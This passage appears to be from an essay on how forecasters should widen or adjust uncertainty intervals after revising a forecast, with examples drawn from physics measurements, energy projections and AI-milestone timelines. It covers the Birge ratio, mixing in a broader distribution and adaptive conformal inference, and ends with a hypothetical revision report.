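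*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Two measurements of the same physical constant differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 7.8% of comparisons. If errors followed a bell curve, this would happen less than once in a million comparisons. The measurements differed by more than their combined uncertainty in 42% of comparisons, not much above the expected 32%. The scientists had estimated ordinary errors fairly well but underestimated how often large ones occur. Widening every range by the same factor would therefore be a crude correction.

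Forecast intervals seem to need more widening than measurement intervals do. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes a formula in which the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by an unknown factor. Its main parameter is roughly the ratio of unsuspected errors to the errors people allowed for. A value of about 1 fits physical measurements and about 3 fits projections of population and energy use. By this formula, an 80% interval would have to be about 1.8 times as wide for the measurements and 3.3 times as wide for the projections.

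They also discuss nearly 400 projections of US energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. This is the closest parallel to someone who revises her forecast date for transformative AI but is no better at judging her own uncertainty. But the projections came without stated probabilities, so the researchers had to assume that each range was meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time.

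### The case against automatic widening

Strong evidence can justify both a large change in a forecast and a narrow range. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval starts in 2030 and the milestone is reached next week. Her new range is a single day outside the old interval, and she has no reason to widen it. Less conclusive evidence, such as an AI that already does nine-tenths of what the milestone requires, can have the same effect to a lesser degree.

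In the astronomers' record, for example, a Caltech team published a range in 1961 that was only 2,000 miles wide and did not overlap the previous one, but it contains the modern value. Widening it automatically would have made the best estimate on the list less precise. But a Soviet team's range from the same year was 6,000 miles wide and missed the modern value by about 140,000 miles, so a reader in 1961 could not have told from the widths which team to believe.

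Very wide ranges are also useless to people who need a forecast. If the forecaster whose lognormal forecast has a median wait of 8 years made her 80% interval 3.3 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, it would run from about five weeks to more than 600 years.

There is also no single correct factor for widening ranges. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which people's 50% ranges missed the true value twice as often as they contained it. Alpert and Raiffa still thought it "not good enough" to tell people to spread out their ranges, because the error varied so much between people and between questions. Bailey found similar variation within institutions, with six leading national laboratories having only slightly heavy tails in their physical measurements but very heavy ones in their chemical analyses.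 For AI, the 80% ranges in the 2025 survey contained the outcome 77.5% of the time. More than tripling their width would have made them far too wide, but those forecasts were for one year ahead and are little evidence about ranges for 2045.

Physicists have not settled whether the uncertainties they state should favour safety over precision, and *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) presents contrasting answers.

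For AI forecasts, the best guide to how wide the new range should be is the cause of the move, which the breakdown shows. If the forecast moved because of new data, and the old forecast had given those data a small but reasonable probability, the updated model's range may be wide enough. If the forecaster found a mistake in her model, she has learned roughly how large her mistakes can be, and the new range should allow for another. In the four-year example, correcting the model lengthened the wait by a quarter, so the allowance should be modest. A forecaster whose past corrections had doubled or halved the wait would need a much larger one.

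### Mixing in a broader distribution

A forecaster can make this allowance without stretching the whole range. She mixes her model's distribution with a broader one, giving each a weight:

final probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × broader probability

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, made an adjustment that amounts to this. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He gave no formula, but a mixture with 75% of the weight on the model would produce his numbers if the broader distribution gave 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035:

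- 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Mixing suits the kind of error that Bailey found because it keeps most of the probability where the model puts it and thickens the tails. Readers can also argue about the weight, which here would mean a 25% chance that the model is a poor guide.

Halstead's adjustment moved probability only towards later dates, since he expected unknown problems to cause delay. Three months later, the big surprise pointed towards earlier dates. Unless a forecaster has a good reason to expect errors on one side, her broader distribution should extend further than the model's at both ends.

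In the same update, Kokotajlo instead made his AC forecast slightly more confident than the model's, because three methods of extrapolation had given nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but weaker evidence than if three people had reached it independently, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

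### The Birge ratio

People tend to judge their own errors leniently, so a rule that calculated the right width would be welcome. Physicists have had one for almost a century. Raymond Birge proposed it for measurements that disagree by more than their uncertainties allow. For n measurements x, each with a standard uncertainty u, and their weighted average x̄, the Birge ratio is

R = √( sum of ((x − x̄) / u)² / (n − 1) )

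A ratio near 1 means that the measurements are about as scattered as expected from their uncertainties. If the ratio is larger, the physicist multiplies every uncertainty by it. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant. The committees that publish standard values for physical constants and particle properties rely on this method, though *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) notes that it lacks statistical foundations.

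For two forecasts, R is the distance between their means divided by √(u₁² + u₂²). If the standard deviation of the forecaster discussed earlier falls from 5 years to 4 and her mean moves 6 years, R is 6 / 6.4, or 0.94, which is within the rule's limit. But the formula assumes independent measurements, and her second forecast uses all the evidence behind the first. Her mean should usually move by only about 3 years, so a 6-year move is two standard deviations from what we should expect.

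Bailey gives the denominator for estimates that share errors:

√(u₁² − 2 × covariance + u₂²)

For a consistent forecaster, the covariance between the two forecasts' errors equals the second forecast's variance, because anything she doesn't know at the second forecast she also didn't know at the first. The denominator is therefore √(25 − 32 + 16), or 3 years.

*Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) points out that the Birge ratio has a version for correlated data, but using it would not make the rule safe to apply to a single revision. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a ratio above 1 about a third of the time. If she widened her range each time that happened and never narrowed it, her ranges would become too wide. The ratio is more useful as a check on revisions pooled from dozens of unrelated questions.

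### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a rule that learns from outcomes instead of revisions. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, which starts at her target, and updates it after each outcome:

next rate = current rate + step × (target − result)

The result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, one miss changes the rate to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so her next range is a 94.5% range instead of a 90% one. A hit would have made it an 89.5% range. Nine hits undo one miss, which is the right balance for someone who should miss one time in ten. Three misses in a row push the rate below zero, so the next range has to include every possible value.

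The method makes no assumptions about how the world behaves. With these settings, the overall miss rate after T outcomes is within 19/T of the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one for conformal methods because it holds only on average over the whole series. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share prices with a much smaller step of 0.005, since large steps make the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. The method's ranges kept their coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, when ranges that did not adapt failed.

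AI forecasters have far fewer outcomes. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target takes 380 outcomes, or 95 years of quarterly questions. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and useful corrections can come much sooner. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges for a quarterly benchmark score miss 30% of the time because her bell curves are too narrow. With a step of 0.05, and ignoring luck, the method would reduce her miss rate to about 15% after three years, so it is worth trying for benchmarks.

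A forecaster can use benchmark results to correct her next range, but she can't do the same for an AGI date, because AGI's arrival ends the series and leaves no next range to correct. She also can't count her old range as a miss just because her new one doesn't overlap it, since the new one may turn out to be wrong. She could apply a correction learned from benchmarks to her AGI range, but only as a minimum, because errors in the trend grow the further ahead she forecasts.

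### A filled-in report

The tables below show the hypothetical four-year revision. The final forecast gives 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a broader curve with the same median and an 80% interval from late 2027 to mid-2047.

| | Old forecast, old milestone | Old forecast, new milestone | New model output | New final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | early 2030 | early 2029 | late 2028 | mid-2028 |
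| 25th percentile | early 2032 | late 2030 | early 2030 | late 2029 |
| Median | early 2036 | early 2034 | early 2032 | early 2032 |
| 75th percentile | early 2042 | late 2038 | early 2035 | mid-2035 |
| 90th percentile | mid-2050 | mid-2045 | late 2038 | early 2040 |
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 10% | 16% | 25% | 27% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | First forecast January 2026, revised December 2026; both versions remain online |
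| Milestone | AI that completes eight-month software projects half the time; the old milestone required 32-month projects |
| Conditions | No war, ban or deliberate slowdown, in either forecast |
| Headline | Median for the new milestone moves two years earlier, from early 2034 to early 2032 |
| Old forecast's probability for the new evidence | 5% for a doubling time of 7.2 months or less |
| Breakdown of the four-year difference | Definition 2 years earlier, model 2 years later, data 4 years earlier, in that order; the data account for 3.2 to 5 years across all orders |
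| Overlap | The 80% intervals for the new milestone overlap from early 2029 to early 2040 |
| Allowance for unknown errors | 20% weight on the broader curve, because the old model had left out slower growth in computing power |
| Next test | 80% interval of 5 to 10 months for the doubling time during 2027 |
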